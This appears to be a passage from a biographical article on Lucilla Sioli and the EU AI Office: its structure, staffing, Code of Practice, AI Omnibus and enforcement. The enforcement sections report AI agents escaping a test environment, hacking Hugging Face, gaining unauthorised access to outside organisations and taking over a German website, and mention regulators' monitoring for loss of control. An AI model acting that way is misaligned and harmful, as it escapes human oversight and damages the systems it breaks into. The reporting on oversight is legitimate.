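| Adviser for International Affairs | Work with partner countries | A Commission official |

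Three of the five units mainly promoted AI or its uses. None of the five dealt with microelectronics or photonics, which had been part of Sioli's directorate, so those subjects had presumably moved elsewhere in DG CNECT. The office had a narrower remit than her old directorate but far more legal responsibility.

Both vacant posts were in the most technical part of the work. On 13 June, Table.Media relayed a report by the French outlet Contexte that Tudorache would lead the AI Safety unit, but four days later Agence Europe listed the post as vacant. It stayed vacant until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The adviser's post took even longer to fill and went to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford (University of Oxford, *Alessandro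 Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

The Commission now planned for more than 140 staff, 40 more than in February, and still had about 80 to recruit. The February plan had also included 80 people from elsewhere, so the increase came from existing Commission staff, who would fill about 60 places instead of 20. The most likely explanation is that the Commission had converted most of a directorate instead of moving a small group into a new body. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, gave a slightly lower total of 130 and expected outside recruitment to continue well into 2025.

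Sioli was the office's only director. Euronews mistakenly wrote that a director would lead each of its five "departments". The Commission calls them units, and Agence Europe and MLex both refer to the person in charge of AI Safety as a head of unit. Sioli was already a director before June, so the appointment gave her a new title and new duties but apparently no promotion.

Sources also disagree about when the office began. The European Commission (2024), in a reply to the EU's Court of Auditors, wrote that it was "established in February 2024", while the abstract of Sioli's machine-learning conference talk, *View of AI from the European Commission* (Sioli, 2024), gives June. Both dates are defensible, because the office existed in law from 21 February, when the January decision took effect, but had no structure of its own until 16 June, the day Sioli became its head.

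## Running the AI Office: work and public views since June 2024

In July 2024, about a month after becoming head of the AI Office, Sioli spoke at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in Vienna. According to Sioli's abstract, the office would enforce the rules for general-purpose models while also promoting AI. Most of the concrete examples concern promotion, such as supercomputers for start-ups and new applications in robotics, health and climate. The abstract says the EU wants AI to be safe, but it names no particular danger and does not explain how the office would test a model.

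### Promoting AI and supervising it

This double task came from the January 2024 decision rather than from Sioli, but she has defended it. In August 2025 she told CSIS that innovation policy and trust policy were "two sides of the same coin", and she saw "no tradeoff between innovation and regulation". She and Viola had likewise argued in 2021 that rules help AI spread because people use what they trust.

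Much of the office works on promoting AI. By Sioli's count, three or four of its six units make policy or fund research and innovation. According to IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, she is in charge of the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme from April 2025, and of implementing the AI Act. Under the plan, the EU is adding AI chips to its public supercomputers and turning them into "AI factories", which universities and start-ups can use for free. It also wants at least four or five "gigafactories", far larger centres for training the most advanced models. Private companies would mostly manage these centres, and Sioli said that more than 76 groups had expressed interest in building one.

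The argument about trust probably holds for a hospital choosing diagnostic software. It is weaker for consumer products, since ChatGPT became hugely popular before any of the Act's rules applied. Even if trust increases demand, testing and documentation still cost money, so "no tradeoff" is an overstatement.

Giving one office both jobs may also lead it to go easy on companies it hopes will grow. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 after critics complained that it could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In the AI Office the conflict would be sharpest over a European company such as Mistral, because the office wants Europe to have its own advanced models but would also have to investigate their maker. It has less reason to be lenient with OpenAI or Anthropic, so strictness towards American companies is little evidence that it would be equally strict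 with European ones.

Caroli did not raise the objection in the interview. Following her own argument, Sioli could reply that weak supervision would destroy the trust that European companies need. But a lenient decision helps a company immediately, while trust may take years to erode. The office's separate units for promotion and supervision offer some protection, as does the commissioners' final say on infringements, though all the units report to Sioli.

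### The Code of Practice as a checklist

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They cover models that can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a copy of a Commission press release. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher.

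Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Sioli told CSIS that it was "like a checklist, basically": a company that signs agrees to follow certain steps, and officials in Brussels check whether it has. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way, and the office will ask it more questions. Sioli said there was nothing "particularly unfriendly" about this. Signing should therefore make supervision easier for both sides.

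OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code. Google also signed, but complained that parts of it could slow approvals and expose trade secrets, according to *EU's AI Act enters new enforcement phase* (2025). Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Sioli got some details about the Code slightly wrong. She said that 17 independent experts had written it, but Euronews reported in May 2025 that the Commission had appointed thirteen. She may have been counting people who joined later. She also dated its publication to the end of July, but it came out on 10 July, more than two months after its 2 May deadline. Her other dates were right. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* confirms that the rules applied immediately to new models and that providers of older ones had until 2027.

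Sioli stressed that the Commission had not written the Code itself. The Commission did choose the people who led the drafting, however, and that choice caused a dispute. About a week before the work was due to start, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs* that three MEPs were asking how the Commission was picking the chairs. The article adds that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process, presumably referring to Thierry Breton's resignation eight days earlier. As with Sioli's own appointment, the complaint was about how the Commission selects people for important AI posts.

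### Does regulation explain Europe's delay?

Sioli defended the AI Act to CSIS by saying that about 90% of the AI market is not regulated and that Europe is behind because of its fragmented markets.

The first resembles the Commission's old estimate of high-risk uses, which counted applications rather than sales, so it does not show what share of the market the rules affect. The Act also regulates systems that are not high-risk. The transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes have applied since August 2026, and more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models also affect many products indirectly, because many companies build on the same few models. It would have been more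 accurate to say that most AI applications are not subject to the Act's heaviest duties.

Sioli's second claim is stronger. She argued that European companies found it harder to grow because the EU took a long time to become a single market and its capital markets are still divided. The biggest online platforms are therefore American, and they already had the data and cloud computing needed to train large models. The dates support her argument, since American companies built their lead years before the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025.

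This means the AI Act did not cause the original delay, though older EU laws, such as those on data protection, may have contributed. It also doesn't address the complaints from Google and Meta, which were about the future effects of the Act and the Code. Companies that must follow the rules have a reason to call them harmful, just as Sioli had a reason to defend them. She cited the interest in gigafactories as evidence that the Act did not deter investors, but expressions of interest are not binding, and the public would pay part of the cost.

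### China, the United States and the "race"

Asked about China's plan for global AI governance, Sioli welcomed any proposal for international dialogue but said she did not yet know how this one would develop. She added that, besides making models safe from "biological or nuclear impacts", responsible AI requires protecting personal data and respecting copyright, which she thought might be "uncomfortable maybe for certain parts of the world".

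She spoke more warmly of the United States. Europeans and Americans are allies, she said, and should invest together instead of competing. The closest recent cooperation had been in the international network of AI safety institutes, which had just met in Canada. Its members exchange methods for evaluating models and sometimes test a model together, for example to see how it behaves in different languages. The network was looking for a new name because, Sioli said, Britain and the United States had replaced "safety" with "security". Britain had, but the American body had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

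Sioli also wanted to share European AI with poorer countries. She gave the example of software for detecting cancer or managing disasters, which those countries could retrain on their own data.

Caroli ended by asking whether Europe wanted to be in the AI race. Sioli said that AI "doesn't need to be necessarily a race", and that Europe mainly needed the talent and capability to match its economy. A minute earlier, she had said that the EU was "gearing up" to be one of the global leaders. The two statements are compatible, but planning gigafactories that can train the most advanced models looks much like competing. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes how the office went further in April 2026 and convened experts to advise on building such models in Europe.

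### The AI Omnibus

In the same interview Sioli said that companies were asking to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were then due to apply in August 2026. The rules depend on technical standards that spell out how a company can meet a general requirement such as human oversight. The companies did not think these standards would be ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had until the end of August 2025 to report their progress. Sioli would not predict the outcome, and pointed out that Parliament and the Council would have to agree to any new date.

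The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Sioli later presented it to MEPs, according to the European Parliament. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

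The European Commission says on its *European AI Office* page that the amendments should keep the rules "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly". This is in some tension with Sioli's claim that regulation was no impediment, but she had talked about the missing standards, which can leave a company unable to prepare even when it is willing to follow a rule.

### Mythos and severe risks

Sioli made her clearest public statement about a dangerous capability on 6 May 2026, when she discussed Claude Mythos at a hearing of Parliament's internal market committee. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. Sioli told MEPs that the AI Office had held discussions with Anthropic but still had no access (LaCasse, 2026, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

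She said that the office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities", and that the model had become better at hacking because it had become better at many other things. She called this "a concern", since other models would soon catch up and put pressure on Europe's "capacity to defend". She sounded more worried than in 2025. She said that Anthropic would come under the office's enforcement powers in August, and that she hoped the company would keep the promises it had made by signing the Code.

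We know of no public statement by Sioli about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people may be unable to stop it. The Commission, however, lists it among the systemic risks that providers must address. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the American evaluator METR, to help regulators spot signs of models escaping oversight. On 9 October 2026 the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on AI that improves itself (the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page). The following month national representatives discussed the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

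### Enforcement from August 2026

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model (such as ChatGPT), and AI systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems. Marcelin (2026) calls this division "hybrid" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that escalate. The office can first require documents and information, then evaluate the model itself, and finally demand changes, which may include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The Commission can also impose a fine, up to a ceiling that Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives as the higher of two amounts:

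ceiling = the higher of (3% × worldwide annual turnover) and €15 million.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The companies below are invented.

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide annual turnover | €40 billion | €20 million |
| 3% of turnover | €1.2 billion | €0.6 million |
| Ceiling | €1.2 billion | €15 million |
| Ceiling as a share of turnover | 3% | 75% |

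The maximum fine would hurt the large provider and probably bankrupt the small one. *Safer and more transparent AI*, a text from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), notes that the Commission must take proportionality into account, so in practice small companies should pay far less than the maximum.

The office started with its mildest power, the request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, to more than 30 companies according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to cover its three chapters. Sioli had described this system a year earlier.

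Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Brussels for its silence about the first incident. It also objected, in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, that almost everything known about the break-in came from OpenAI, the company responsible.

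*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

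It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The extra duties for models with systemic risk begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Lawyers also point to the Act's exemption for research, which Sioli had cited in the Act's favour. The exemption is based on the assumption that a model can do little harm before its release, and the Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against that. The Commission can still ask how the same companies secure the models they sell in Europe.

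In September the Commission began looking into another incident, discovered by outside researchers, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken over a German website in May. "It is not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost," said Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). Virkkunen and Regnier have spoken publicly for the Commission on enforcement. Sioli's office sends the requests, but it is unclear from the published accounts which decisions were hers.

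### Staff and scientific advice

The office has grown more slowly than its work. In June 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, a number the office reached only in 2026. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told an MEP before the August deadline that more than 40 staff worked in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. But in late July Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The lower figure may leave out support staff or reflect departures. On either count, roughly a quarter of the office was responsible for testing the most advanced AI models.

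LaCasse cites an April Politico report that some officials inside the office considered it understaffed and without enough authority in the EU hierarchy to handle a major crisis. In May, five MEPs wrote a letter about its resources. The Commission then advertised for 40 more people, mainly technical experts, lawyers and operations staff. De Biase (2026), in *L’AI Office si rafforza*, noted that it also wanted social scientists and forecasters, including people who can use game theory to model competition between AI companies. De Biase took the emphasis on security, risk assessment and software engineering as a sign that the Commission meant to examine the models in depth and not just check paperwork.

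Alessandro Abate became the office's lead scientific adviser in July 2026, two years after it opened and after a long search. The appointment gave Sioli the senior technical adviser she had lacked. Abate's field at Oxford is verification and control, which includes methods for proving mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for large language models. The University of Oxford says he will support the office's assessment of general-purpose models. In November the Commission's website still listed him as a member of the Scientific Panel, the independent body that advises the office. If the listing was up to date, he was working for the office while also sitting on the panel.

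Sioli was almost certainly still in charge in early December 2026, although official pages do not fully confirm it. The organisation chart on the AI Office's page shows units and advisers' posts but does not name the office's head. Bertuzzi reported in December 2025 that more leadership changes were likely after a recent departure, but Sioli was still director at the hearing in May 2026, and the Commission has not announced a successor.
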